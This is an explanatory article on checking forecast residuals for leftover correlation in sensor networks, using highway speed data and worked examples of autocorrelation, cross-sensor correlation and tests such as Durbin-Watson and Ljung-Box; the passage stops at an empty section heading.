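# Checking Forecast Residuals for Missed Dependencies in Sensor Networks

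## Forecasts, residuals and the meaning of white noise

A residual check judges a forecasting model by the pattern of its residuals, the differences between the readings it predicted and the actual ones. If the residuals are correlated over time or between instruments, the model has probably missed a dependency in the data. In *Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data*, Zambon and Alippi (2023) trace the idea to tests that James Durbin and Geoffrey Watson devised around 1950 for single time series. The check is also part of the Box-Jenkins method, a standard procedure for building time series models. According to the textbook chapter *Statistical Models*, the modeller fits a model, checks whether its residuals are white noise (roughly, a series with no correlation left in it) and tries another model if they are not. Zambon and Alippi work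 on the harder case of sensor networks, where hundreds or thousands of linked instruments report at once.

### A network of road detectors

*Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) uses speed readings from 207 loop detectors, which are wire coils under the road surface, on the highways of Los Angeles County. The readings run from March to June 2012 and are grouped into five-minute windows. This dataset, METR-LA, has since become a common benchmark for forecasting models. The version in *GaAN* (2018) has 34,272 time steps, or 119 days. The network is small compared with the system that monitors California's freeways, which has over 18,000 detector stations, according to *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2021).

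Speeds at nearby detectors tend to move together, and a sensor graph records which detectors count as nearby. Its nodes are the sensors. Its edges, which may carry weights, mark pairs that the analyst expects to be related. Li and colleagues measured the distance by road between every two detectors and gave each pair the weight

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

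where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances. Beyond a cut-off distance they set the weight to zero. Two detectors half a standard deviation apart therefore get a weight of 0.78, and two detectors a full standard deviation apart get 0.37. The graph that results has 1,515 edges, by the count in *Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training* (2025), out of 42,642 possible ordered pairs.

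Distance by road matters because two detectors on opposite carriageways can be a few metres apart and record very different speeds. Direction also matters. Li and colleagues point out that downstream traffic affects a detector's future speed more than upstream traffic does, so they let the edge from one detector to another differ from the edge in the opposite direction.

The analyst still chooses the graph, which need not be based on the sensors' locations. In *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023) linked 485 electricity meters at small and medium-sized businesses by the similarity of their readings.

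### From forecast to residual

A forecaster is a rule that predicts future readings from past ones, and its horizon is how far ahead it predicts. The usual task on METR-LA is to predict the next 12 readings from the last 12, which cover an hour.

Some forecasters predict each sensor's readings only from its own recent readings, so a traffic jam one junction ahead has no effect on a detector's forecast until it reaches that detector. A spatio-temporal graph neural network also uses neighbouring sensors. It encodes each sensor's recent readings as a list of numbers, updates each list with messages computed from the lists of adjacent sensors in the graph, and uses a final layer to convert the result into a forecast.

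Whatever the forecaster, the residual of sensor $i$ at time $t$ is the observed value minus the forecast:

$$r_{t,i} = x_{t,i} - \hat{x}_{t,i}.$$

If the forecast was 58 miles per hour and the detector measured 55, the residual is −3. An innovation is the one-step-ahead residual of a forecaster or filter that updates with each new reading. The term is most often used with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a system's state and corrects it whenever a measurement arrives. *Forecast diagnostics*, a chapter of an applied time series text, uses "innovations" for these one-step errors.

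Which residuals are worth checking depends on the data they come from and the forecast horizon. Software often reports residuals from the same data that set the model's parameters. The course slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warn that such "fitted values" are often not true forecasts, because the parameters already reflect the readings being predicted. Li and colleagues avoid this by training on 70% of the data and keeping a separate 20% for testing. Unlike one-step forecasts, hour-long forecasts issued five minutes apart overlap, so a single accident can push a dozen residuals in the same direction even if the forecaster did everything right.

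### Three kinds of correlation

Correlation measures how far two quantities move together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two residual series $a$ and $b$ that each average zero, it is

$$\frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 \; \sum_t b_t^2}}.$$

The table shows invented residuals, in miles per hour, for four detectors over eight readings. Each column averages zero. A positive residual means traffic moved faster than the forecast.

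| Time | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 08:05 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 08:10 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| 08:15 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 08:20 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 08:25 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 08:30 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 08:35 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its earlier values at a stated lag. At lag one, it is calculated by multiplying each residual by the one before it, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared residuals. For D, where the forecasts are too low for four readings in a row and then too high for three, the products add up to 18 and the squares to 30, so the autocorrelation is 0.60. For A, the same calculation gives 2/30, or 0.07.

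Same-time correlation compares two sensors at the same moment. Sensors A and C have a same-time correlation of 0.86, which could happen if a shower slowed traffic on both stretches of road at once.

Lagged cross-correlation compares one sensor's residual with another sensor's earlier residual. B's residual has a correlation of 0.94 with A's residual from five minutes earlier. The correlation between A's residual and B's earlier one is only −0.04.

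Detector B in this table has an autocorrelation of 0.05 and a same-time correlation with A of 0.20, so a check of each series on its own would find almost nothing, even though A's last error predicts most of B's next one. Chang, Jiang and Shao (2022) make the same point about share prices in *Testing the Martingale Difference Hypothesis in High Dimension*, where each stock can look unpredictable from its own history while another stock's past returns predict it.

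### White noise and two stronger properties

White noise is a zero-mean series whose values are uncorrelated across time and, when several sensors are tested, across sensors. Textbook definitions for a single series usually also require a finite, constant variance. Zero mean and lack of correlation are separate conditions, and a forecaster's residuals can meet one but not the other. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* notes that forecasts from a model with autocorrelated errors are still unbiased, but their prediction intervals are usually wider than necessary.

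Papers differ on whether white noise can include correlations between residuals at the same moment, which matters for networks. Chang and colleagues test for white noise by comparing values at lags of one or more, so a pair like A and C, related only at the same moment, could pass. Zambon and Alippi test the hypothesis that all pairs of residuals are uncorrelated, including same-time pairs, and A and C would violate it.

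People often say "white noise" when they mean something stronger. There are three properties here, and each of them implies the ones listed before it:

- Uncorrelated: $E(r_t\, r_{t-j}) = 0$ for every lag $j \geq 1$. This rules out any straight-line relation between a residual and an earlier one.
- Unpredictable in the mean, or a martingale difference: $E(r_t \mid r_{t-1}, r_{t-2}, \ldots) = 0$. This rules out any formula, straight-line or curved, that predicts the next residual's average from past residuals.
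- Independent: the past has no bearing on the distribution of the next residual. This rules out every kind of relation, including one in which large errors of either sign tend to follow large errors.

Forecasters most want the middle property. Rolla (2023) explains in *Testing the martingale difference hypothesis using martingale difference divergence function* that it makes the overall average the best prediction of the next value from the past, in the squared-error sense. For residuals that average is zero, so no correction built from past residuals would lower the expected squared error. In a network, the past must include the past of every sensor, or B would go undetected.

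Independence is a stronger condition than a point forecast needs. *IID Time Series Testing* (2022) describes white noise in which a large value makes another large value likely soon after, but doesn't help predict its sign. This dependence matters for reliable prediction intervals, but much less for forecasting the expected speed.

The term "white noise" can be confusing because it has two meanings. *Statistical Models* separates "weak" white noise (uncorrelated) from "strong" white noise (independent and identically distributed), and assumes the strong kind unless it states otherwise. *Time Series*, another university text, also works mainly with strong white noise, for simplicity. The distinction disappears if the residuals are jointly Gaussian, because their means and covariances then determine the whole distribution, so uncorrelated residuals are also independent. Traffic residuals are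 unlikely to be Gaussian, since a sudden jam produces errors far larger than a bell curve allows.

### Significance level, p-value and power

A correlation computed from a finite stretch of data is almost never exactly zero, even for white noise, so the analyst has to decide how far from zero is too far. LibreTexts' *Assessing the Residuals* states that for a long series of independent, identically distributed residuals, the sample autocorrelations are approximately normal with mean zero and variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of readings. About 95% of them should then fall within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$.

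With the eight readings in the table, this band runs from −0.69 to 0.69, though the approximation is crude for so few readings. D's autocorrelation of 0.60 lies inside the band, so the pattern in the column could be due to chance, even though it looks clear. With a full day of 288 readings, the band shrinks to ±0.12, and a value of 0.60 would be far outside it.

The significance level is the probability of a false alarm, in which the test rejects white noise when the residuals are white. The analyst chooses this level in advance. The 95% band corresponds to a level of 5%. Even with a flawless forecaster, testing each of the 207 detectors separately at that level would produce about ten false alarms on average.

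The p-value is the probability, if the residuals were white, of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed. In *Forecasting in R*, Hyndman runs a test that pools the first ten autocorrelations of the residuals from a forecast of Saudi oil production, and gets a p-value of 0.2475. White noise would give a result at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the test gives no reason to reject whiteness. This doesn't mean that the residuals have a 25% chance of being white, because the calculation assumes that they are.

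Power is the probability that the test detects a correlation when one exists. Suppose the true lag-one autocorrelation is 0.2. With 100 readings, the 5% band is ±0.196, and the test detects the correlation only about half the time. With 400 readings, it detects it about 98% of the time. Passing the test on a short record is therefore weak evidence that the model is good.

With long records, by contrast, even very small autocorrelations can be significant. The test portion of METR-LA, a fifth of the data, has about 6,850 time steps, which gives a band of about ±0.024. An autocorrelation of 0.03 would be significant, but a linear correction based on it would remove less than 0.1% of the residual variance.

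Power also depends on how many kinds of departure a test is designed to detect. Chang and colleagues argue that a test able to detect every violation of the martingale difference property may have little practical benefit, since tests built to handle infinitely many lags can have very low power. They let the user choose which kinds of dependence to test for.

### Accuracy measures need a rival

Forecasters are usually assessed by the size of their errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the residuals with their signs removed. The mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares, so a few large errors weigh heavily. Its square root (RMSE) is in the original units.

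MAE and RMSE can rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues tested several models, including a historical average and ARIMA, a classical model that forecasts from recent values and recent errors. At 15 minutes ahead on METR-LA, ARIMA had a better MAE than the historical average (3.99 against 4.16) but a worse RMSE (8.21 against 7.80).

A bigger limitation is that an error score means little without another score to compare it with. Cini and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of it, on each METR-LA detector's own history and got an MAE of 3.54 miles per hour. Adding messages from neighbouring detectors reduced the MAE to 3.24. When they gave each detector its own small set of trainable parameters, the MAE was 3.15 without neighbours and 3.06 with them, a smaller gap. The neighbours therefore help, and 3.06 is the best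 of the four scores, but these scores don't show whether a much better forecaster is possible.

On artificial data, researchers can work out the lowest achievable error because they know how much noise they added. In one of Cini and colleagues' simulated networks, the lowest achievable MAE was 0.3192. A graph model reached 0.3193, while a model that treated each sensor separately reached only 0.3999. For real road data, the lowest achievable error is unknown.

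Residual correlation can be judged without a rival model because its benchmark is zero. Columns A and D in the table contain the same eight numbers in a different order, so both have an MAE of 1.75 and an MSE of 3.75, and no accuracy measure of this kind can distinguish them. Their autocorrelations, however, are 0.07 and 0.60, respectively. Cini and colleagues recommend correlation tests as a complement to error scores, but note that the tests do not measure how much a model could improve.

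## Why leftover correlation points to a missing dependency

Zero is the right benchmark for residual correlation because of a property of the best possible forecast, where "best" means having the lowest expected squared error. The argument has two premises:

1. The best forecast leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every quantity available at the time of the forecast.
2. Past residuals were available at the time of the forecast.

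So if residuals correlate with earlier residuals, the forecast was not the best, and the same information supports a better one.

### The proof

Let $r$ be a residual and $z$ any quantity available at the time of the forecast, such as a neighbouring sensor's last residual. Assume both have mean zero. Now add $bz$ to the forecast, where $b$ is a number still to be chosen. The residual becomes $r - bz$, and its expected square is

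$$E[(r-bz)^2] = E(r^2) - 2b\,E(rz) + b^2 E(z^2).$$

As a function of $b$ this is a parabola, with its lowest point at $b = E(rz)/E(z^2)$. At that point

$$E[(r-bz)^2] = (1-\rho^2)\,E(r^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $r$ and $z$. Unless $\rho$ is zero, the new forecast beats the old one, so the old one was not the best.

By the same formula, a linear correction removes a share $\rho^2$ of the error variance. This is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 1% for a correlation of 0.1. The corresponding reductions in RMSE are only 13% and 0.5%. These are minimum figures, since a correction that is nonlinear or combines several past residuals may remove more. They also assume that the analyst has the right $b$ and that the relation persists.

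"The same information" covers more than the model's current input. A typical road forecaster reads the last 12 values. Its latest residual compares the newest reading with a forecast made from the 12 readings before it, and the oldest of those has already dropped out of the current window. So even the best possible function of 12 readings can leave autocorrelated residuals. More training on the same window won't help, because the model is missing a dependency on older readings. Zambon and Alippi suggest changing the width of the input window, or the architecture, when correlation over time is the bigger problem.

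### Two sensors

Suppose sensor A records pure noise with variance 1, and sensor B partly repeats A one step later:

$$B_t = 0.6\,A_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is B's own noise, also with variance 1. B's total variance is $0.36 + 1 = 1.36$.

A forecaster that treats each sensor alone can do nothing here. A's past does not predict A, and B's past does not predict B, so the best forecast for both is their average, zero. The residuals are then simply the readings. Both autocorrelations are zero, and so is the same-time correlation. The lagged cross-correlation between B's residual and A's previous one is

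$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{1 \times 1.36}} \approx 0.51.$$

The squared correlation is 0.26, so the correction reduces B's error variance by 26%, from 1.36 to 1. The best $b$ is 0.6, which restores the missing term exactly. The remaining error is $e_t$, which cannot be predicted from past data.

"Dependency" here means that the past of one series improves the forecast of another. This is the economist Clive Granger's sense of predictive causality, which Cini and colleagues also adopt. The correlation does not show that A causes B, because a patch of fog that drifts over A and reaches B one step later could produce the same numbers. A's readings would improve B's forecast just as much in that case.

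Correlated readings are weaker evidence of a missing dependency than correlated residuals. Two detectors that both record slower traffic at eight every weekday have similar readings, but each detector's own history already covers the rush hour. *How Much Graph Is Too Much?* (2026) makes this point about sensor graphs, which can describe a real relation without improving a forecast. It therefore judges graphs by forecast error, comparing them with randomized graphs and with a model that uses only each sensor's own history. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (2026) measured the correlation between sensors that remains after accounting for each sensor's own value. On datasets where this correlation was stronger, graph models tended to have a larger advantage over ARIMA. This fits the two-detector example, though other differences between the datasets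 could contribute to the pattern.

Simulations give a cleaner test because the missing dependency is known. Cini and colleagues made each sensor's next reading depend on its neighbours' past readings in the simulated network where a graph model almost reached the lowest achievable error. They applied the AZ-whiteness test, which adds up the signs of products of residuals at linked sensors or successive times. Its statistic should usually lie within ±2 if the residuals are uncorrelated. The spatial statistic was 53.5 for a recurrent network that ignored neighbours and −0.3 for the graph model.

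Leftover correlation can also come from differences between sensors that the model doesn't capture. In the second network, sensors followed different rules, and a graph model with one shared set of parameters had a statistic over time of 13.8. Giving each sensor a few parameters of its own reduced the statistic to 1.4 and the MAE from 0.381 to 0.320, against an optimum of 0.319. A model may also fail to use information it receives. In the first network, a recurrent model that took all sensors' readings as one long input had a higher error than the model that ignored neighbours, and its statistic over time was 261.

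### Where the idea came from

*A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory* (Kailath, 1974) traces the idea to Herman Wold's 1938 dissertation. Wold replaced a series of correlated values with an equivalent uncorrelated series by keeping only the part of each value that earlier values do not predict. Andrey Kolmogorov soon built a theory of prediction on this. Norbert Wiener and Pesi Masani apparently named these parts "innovations" in the mid-1950s.

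In *An innovations approach to least-squares estimation* (1968), Kailath turned the idea into a general method. It first "whitens" the observations with a reversible operation that uses only the past, then solves the easier problem with white noise. Kailath recalls that colleagues were sceptical when he proposed that the innovations are white under very general conditions, which he proved in April 1967. The simpler version of his proof uses the result proved above, that the error of the best estimate is uncorrelated with past observations.

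Adding each forecast back to its residual recovers the reading, so the residuals carry the same information as the readings. *An Innovations Approach to Least-Squares Estimation* (Gevers and Kailath, 1973) developed such representations for data recorded at separate time steps. For a linear forecaster, checking residuals against all earlier residuals, at every sensor and every lag, therefore amounts to checking them against all earlier readings. If all those correlations are zero, no other linear forecast from the readings does better. For a neural network, zero correlations don't guarantee this, but leftover correlation still points to a missing dependency.

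Whiteness tests, which check for correlation over time in a single series, were already about twenty years old when Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, gave a correlation test of whether a Kalman filter is working optimally. The filter's gain sets how far each measurement shifts the estimate. If the gain is wrong, the innovations, which are the differences between the measurements and the filter's predictions, are correlated over time.

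Mehra's test checks the filter's gain but not the assumptions behind it. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) points out that the gain can be right even when the assumed noise variances are far off. For example, doubling both the assumed process and measurement noise variances doesn't change the gain or the innovations, so the forecasts are still fine. But it doubles the filter's stated error variance, which makes the prediction intervals wrong.

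*An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for a linear system with constant parameters and white measurement noise independent of the process noise, the innovations are white exactly when the process noise is white. The paper's filter applies this result by adjusting its model of the process noise to minimize the autocorrelation of its innovations.

Zambon and Alippi extended the argument to sensor networks in *AZ-whiteness test* (2022). They write that if the residuals on a sensor graph are not white, the data contain information the model has not used, and the forecasts can improve. This is true for one-step errors at different times when the forecaster is meant to minimize squared error. They leave these conditions implicit, and sensor networks often don't meet them.

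### Correlation at the same moment

Suppose it starts to rain at 08:03 on two stretches of road. Both detectors read lower than forecast at 08:05, and their residuals are correlated. No forecast made from the readings up to 08:00 could have anticipated this. If the shared shock and each detector's own noise have equal variance, even the best forecaster leaves a same-time correlation of 0.5. This correlation is not evidence of a missed dependency, because the neighbour's 08:05 residual was not available at 08:00. A rain forecast might have helped, but it would add information beyond the detector readings.

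Same-time correlation can also come from a missed dependency. Suppose the earlier example also has a sensor C, which follows A by the same rule as B but with its own noise. If the forecaster ignores A, the residuals of B and C have a same-time correlation of $0.36/1.36 = 0.26$, which disappears once the forecaster uses A. The large spatial statistic in the simulation by Cini and colleagues also came from a missed dependency, because they gave each sensor independent noise.

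The lagged correlations help tell the two cases apart. In the example with C, the residuals of B and C also correlate with A's previous residual. If a linear forecaster leaves no lagged correlation anywhere in the network, no linear use of the readings will remove the same-time correlation. It therefore makes sense to check the lagged correlations first.

Some papers treat any spatial pattern in the errors as a defect. *Spatially-informed transformers* (2025) calls it "a systematic failure to model the underlying physics". The paper tests this view on a simulated field using Moran's I, which is near zero when errors are scattered at random and positive when similar errors cluster. A standard transformer scored 0.45 and the paper's own model scored 0.02, which the paper presents as a success.

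But even a perfect one-step forecaster would leave spatially clustered errors on the simulated data. Each new field equals 0.8 times the last one plus a fresh shock, and the shocks have the same spatial correlation as the field. That correlation is 0.92 between adjacent grid points, or about 0.8 once the simulated measurement noise is added. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a model is close to the best possible.

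Same-time correlation still matters when estimating the joint uncertainty of several sensors. Suppose the residuals of the 207 Los Angeles detectors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The error of the network's average speed then has a standard deviation 4.6 times as large as it would if the residuals were independent, an increase that single-sensor prediction intervals would not show.

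Models of joint uncertainty therefore separate correlation at the same time from correlation across time. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (2024) calls these "contemporaneous covariance" and "cross-covariance". Real traffic residuals often contain both, as *Error Adjustment Based on Spatiotemporal Correlation Fusion for Traffic Forecasting* (2025) found for a graph network on Californian data. In *Teger*, Moghadas, Rodrigo Bonet and colleagues (2026) found that residuals at linked detectors in Brussels stayed correlated for up to about 40 minutes. They modelled the errors jointly, and including the sensor graph improved a score for the uncertainty of the network total by 4% to 13% on four datasets. The graph also affects how their model uses past errors, so not all of this gain comes from modelling same-time correlation.

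### Forecasts several steps ahead

Forecasts for more than one step ahead have correlated errors even when they are the best possible. Take a sensor whose reading is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise $e_t$ with variance 1. The best forecast three steps ahead is $0.9^3$ times the latest reading, and its error is

$$r_t = e_t + 0.9\,e_{t-1} + 0.81\,e_{t-2}.$$

The next error, $r_{t+1}$, shares two of these noise terms, and the one after that shares one. The error variance is $1 + 0.81 + 0.656 = 2.466$. The covariance at lag one is $0.9 + 0.81 \times 0.9 = 1.629$, and at lag two it is 0.81. The autocorrelations are therefore 0.66 at lag one, 0.33 at lag two and zero from lag three on.

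Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, show that the best squared-error forecast $h$ steps ahead leaves errors that are uncorrelated beyond lag $h-1$. Errors at shorter lags can be correlated because the forecast is issued before they can be observed. For example, the three-step forecast for 08:15 goes out at 08:00, before anyone can observe the errors for 08:05 and 08:10. For hour-ahead forecasts at five-minute intervals, only correlation at lag 12 or more is by itself evidence of a missing dependency.

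The same is true between sensors. If the forecaster in the two-sensor example predicts two steps ahead, A's reading at $t-1$ is not yet available when it forecasts B at $t$. The best forecast for B is then zero, which leaves an unavoidable lagged cross-correlation of 0.51. At one step ahead, the same correlation was a sign of a missed dependency that accounted for 26% of the variance.

This affects whiteness tests on neural forecasters. Zambon and Alippi allow a residual to be a list of errors, one for each step of the horizon, and their test compares the lists from consecutive times. With a horizon of 12, consecutive lists share 11 target times, so even the best forecaster would leave correlated residuals. This makes a rejection of whiteness over time hard to interpret. Cini and colleagues avoided the problem in their simulations by forecasting one step ahead.

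The simplest check that still works at long horizons is to compare each error only with errors observed before the forecast was issued, including one-step errors from the same forecaster. The one-step error for 08:00 is available to the 08:15 forecast, so any correlation between the two is evidence of a missed dependency. Patton and Timmermann describe a joint test of this kind across all horizons. They also show that, if the series is stationary (its mean, variance and autocovariances stay constant), the best forecaster's error variance never shrinks as the horizon grows. In the example above, it rises from 1 to 1.81 to 2.47. A forecaster with smaller errors an hour ahead than half an hour ahead therefore has a problem at the shorter horizon.

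### Forecasters trained on absolute error

A forecaster that minimizes absolute error estimates the median of the next reading, while one that minimizes squared error estimates its mean. For skewed data the median and mean differ, and so does the pattern in a good forecaster's residuals.

On a hypothetical road, speed is close to 60 miles per hour normally and 30 in a jam. Jams account for 10% of readings in light traffic and 30% in heavy traffic. Light and heavy traffic each last many hours at a stretch and take up half the time, and the forecaster can tell which one applies. The table compares the two best forecasts, ignoring small everyday variation in the averages.

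| Best forecast for | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | MAE | MSE | Autocorrelation of residuals | Autocorrelation of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 60 | 60 | 6 | 180 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Squared error | 57 | 51 | 9 | 135 | 0 | 0.06 |

The median forecast is too high by 3 miles per hour on average in light traffic and by 9 in heavy traffic, so its residuals are autocorrelated. An autocorrelation of 0.06 would be significant on a record as long as the METR-LA test set. A forecast with a lower squared error does exist, as the correlation indicates, but switching to it would raise the MAE from 6 to 9. A team that had chosen MAE as its target would make its forecasts worse by removing the autocorrelation.

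Patton and Timmermann give a general rule that, for any loss function, the "generalized forecast error", the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast, should be unpredictable. For squared error, this slope is proportional to the ordinary error, so the familiar check applies. For absolute error, it is the sign of the error, so the next reading should be equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, whatever the forecaster knows.

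The distinction matters only if the shape or spread of the distribution changes predictably, as it does between light and heavy traffic. Patton and Timmermann show that if only the mean changes, the errors of the best one-step forecasts are uncorrelated under any loss function, though they may be biased. If the distribution is always symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so the two kinds of training have the same target.

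Economists have long used residual correlation to judge whether professional forecasters are rational. Patton and Timmermann warn that economists may have been too quick to call some forecasters irrational, because the tests assumed squared-error loss. Their earlier paper, *Properties of Optimal Forecasts*, showed that all the standard properties of a good forecast can fail when the loss is asymmetric and the data are nonlinear. A power company's loss is asymmetric if running short of electricity costs more than having too much.

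The AZ-whiteness test uses the signs of residuals, so it suits a one-step forecaster trained on absolute error. It could reject the squared-error forecaster in the table, even though that forecaster is the best possible under squared error. Zambon and Alippi require residuals with a median of zero and recommend subtracting the median if it is not. Subtracting one value would not help here, because the median residual is 3 in light traffic and 9 in heavy traffic. They call their analysis "metric-agnostic", which is true of the calculation, but whether a rejection means that the model has failed at its task depends on the loss.

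### Correlation that comes from the data

Even when a better forecast exists, the dependency behind it may lie in the recording equipment. Zambon and Alippi list problems in collecting or preprocessing the data and changes in the process over time as possible causes of leftover correlation, but say their analysis does not identify which one is responsible. One such data problem is software filling in values for a detector that has stopped reporting.

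Smoothing can also cause leftover correlation. Suppose a logger reports the average of the last two raw measurements. If the raw measurements are white noise, the reported values have an autocorrelation of 0.5, because consecutive values share a measurement. By the $\rho^2$ rule, correcting the forecast with the last residual removes 25% of the variance. This improves the forecast of the logged value, but only because half of that value comes from a raw measurement taken before the forecast.

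A change in the process can also leave autocorrelated residuals. If the forecasts run 1 unit too low for the first half of a record and 1 unit too high for the second half, with added white noise of variance 1, the residuals have an autocorrelation of about 0.5 at every short lag. In this case the forecaster needs to adapt to the new level, and adding a neighbouring sensor or a longer window may not be the right remedy.

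In fault detection, engineers assume the model is right and attribute correlated residuals to faulty equipment. Frisk, in *Residual Generation in Linear Stochastic Systems*, explains that the innovations of a Kalman filter have zero mean and are white when there is no fault, so detecting a fault reduces to a whiteness test. Modellers who trust the equipment would instead attribute the same correlation to an error in the model, and the two causes cannot be told apart from the residuals alone. Frisk adds that the approach breaks down when the system is subject to unknown disturbances that no one can reasonably describe as random noise.

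A wrong clock can make the two explanations easy to confuse. Suppose two detectors register the same slowdown at the same moment, but one stamps its readings five minutes late. Its residuals will correlate with the other's earlier residuals, just as B's did with A's. A forecaster that learns this lag will have smaller errors on the recorded data, but its forecast for the late detector at 08:05 will describe the traffic at 08:00.

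## Standard tests over time and across sensors

Comparing one correlation with a band of $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$ tests a single lag for a single sensor. A network has many lags and thousands of pairs of sensors, so testing each one separately at the 5% level would produce many false alarms. The standard tests therefore combine many correlations into one statistic whose distribution is known for white noise. The oldest tests check one sensor's residuals over time. Others compare sensors at the same moment, and multivariate tests cover every pair of sensors at every lag.

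### Durbin-Watson and Breusch-Godfrey

The Durbin-Watson statistic compares each residual with the one before it:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(r_t - r_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t^2}.$$

Multiplying out the square shows that $d$ is roughly $2(1-\hat\rho_1)$, where $\hat\rho_1$ is the lag-one autocorrelation. So $d$ is near 2 for white noise, near 0 if consecutive residuals are almost equal, and near 4 if they keep switching sign. For detector D in the invented table of eight readings, the squared differences add up to 19 and the squared residuals to 30, so $d$ is 0.63. For detector A, $d$ is 51/30, or 1.70.

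The Durbin-Watson test's null hypothesis is that a regression's errors have no autocorrelation. The alternative is that each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus independent noise, so the test is designed to detect only correlation at lag one. If a detector's errors resemble only those from the same time the day before, 288 readings earlier, the test statistic $d$ stays near 2, as it would without autocorrelation. The exact critical value depends on the regression's inputs, so Durbin and Watson published lower and upper bounds for it. When testing for positive autocorrelation, a value of $d$ below the lower bound is significant, a value above the upper bound is not, and a value in between is inconclusive.

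The test is also not valid if the model's inputs include the series' own past, as they do in almost every sensor forecaster. Suppose a sensor's reading is 0.5 times the previous reading plus an error, and each error is 0.5 times the previous error plus fresh noise. The errors have an autocorrelation of 0.5, so $d$ should be about 1. But regressing each reading on the previous one gives a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the fit absorbs part of the correlation in the errors. The residuals then have an autocorrelation of only 0.2, and $d$ is about 1.6. The model has still missed a dependency, since also using the reading before last would reduce the forecast's error variance by 6%.

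The Breusch-Godfrey test, from 1978, solves this with a second regression. The analyst regresses each residual on the model's original inputs and the previous $p$ residuals, and records the share of variance explained, $R^2$. Under the null hypothesis of no autocorrelation at any lag up to $p$, $(n-p)R^2$ has approximately a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.0625 for $p=1$. With 100 residuals the statistic is about 6.2, above the 5% critical value of 3.84. Squaring the residuals' own autocorrelation and multiplying by 100 would give only 4.

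### Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box

For white noise, $\sqrt{n}\,\hat\rho_k$ is approximately standard normal at each lag $k$, and the values at different lags are approximately independent. Box and Pierce (1970) therefore added up the squares over the first $h$ lags. Ljung and Box (1978) adjusted the weights, because only $n-k$ products contribute to the autocorrelation at lag $k$:

$$Q_{BP} = n\sum_{k=1}^{h}\hat\rho_k^2, \qquad Q_{LB} = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}.$$

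The Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box tests both have the null hypothesis that the first $h$ autocorrelations of the residuals are all zero. If the residuals are independent and identically distributed, both test statistics approximately follow a chi-square distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom. In short records, the Ljung-Box statistic is closer to that distribution.

For 500 residuals with autocorrelations of 0.12, 0.05 and −0.04 at the first three lags, the three terms of the Ljung-Box sum are 7.24, 1.26 and 0.81, so $Q$ is about 9.3. This exceeds 7.8, the 5% critical value for three degrees of freedom, so the test rejects whiteness with a p-value of about 0.025. The Box-Pierce statistic is 9.25.

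Suppose the analyst tests 20 lags, and the 17 extra ones are noise. Each adds about 1 to $Q$ on average, which brings it to about 26. The critical value for 20 degrees of freedom is 31.4, so the test no longer rejects, although the evidence at lag one is the same. If the true autocorrelation is 0.12 at lag one and zero elsewhere, a one-lag test on 500 residuals detects it about 76% of the time, and a 20-lag test only about 28%.

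| Test | Null hypothesis | Reach | Suitable if the model uses past readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durbin-Watson | No lag-one autocorrelation | Lag 1 | No |
| Breusch-Godfrey | No autocorrelation up to lag $p$ | Lags 1 to $p$ | Yes, for regressions |
| Box-Pierce | First $h$ autocorrelations are zero | Lags 1 to $h$ | After a correction for fitted parameters |
| Ljung-Box | First $h$ autocorrelations are zero | Lags 1 to $h$ | After the same correction |

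The choice of $h$ is a compromise. Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, recommends 10 lags for data without a seasonal cycle and two full cycles for data with one, because seasonal models often leave correlation at multiples of the cycle. His simulations on white noise show that too many lags also raise the false alarm rate in short records. With 10 lags and a nominal level of 5%, the test wrongly rejected about 6.5% of series with 50 readings and 6% of those with 100. Hyndman's R function *checkresiduals* follows the same advice but caps the number of lags at a fifth of the number of readings, unless the model has so many parameters that the test needs more. It runs Breusch-Godfrey on linear regressions and Ljung-Box on everything else.

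For road detectors, the two-cycle rule makes the test less sensitive to dependence at a single lag. The rule gives 576 lags, and $Q$ has to exceed its expected value by about 57 to be significant. On the METR-LA test set, with about 6,850 time steps, a single autocorrelation would have to be about 0.09 to do this on its own, almost four times the single-lag band of 0.024. Separate tests on a few short lags and on the lags around one day make more sense.

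All these tests work on one series. Detector B, whose errors follow A's, would pass every one of them.

### Fitted parameters and held-out residuals

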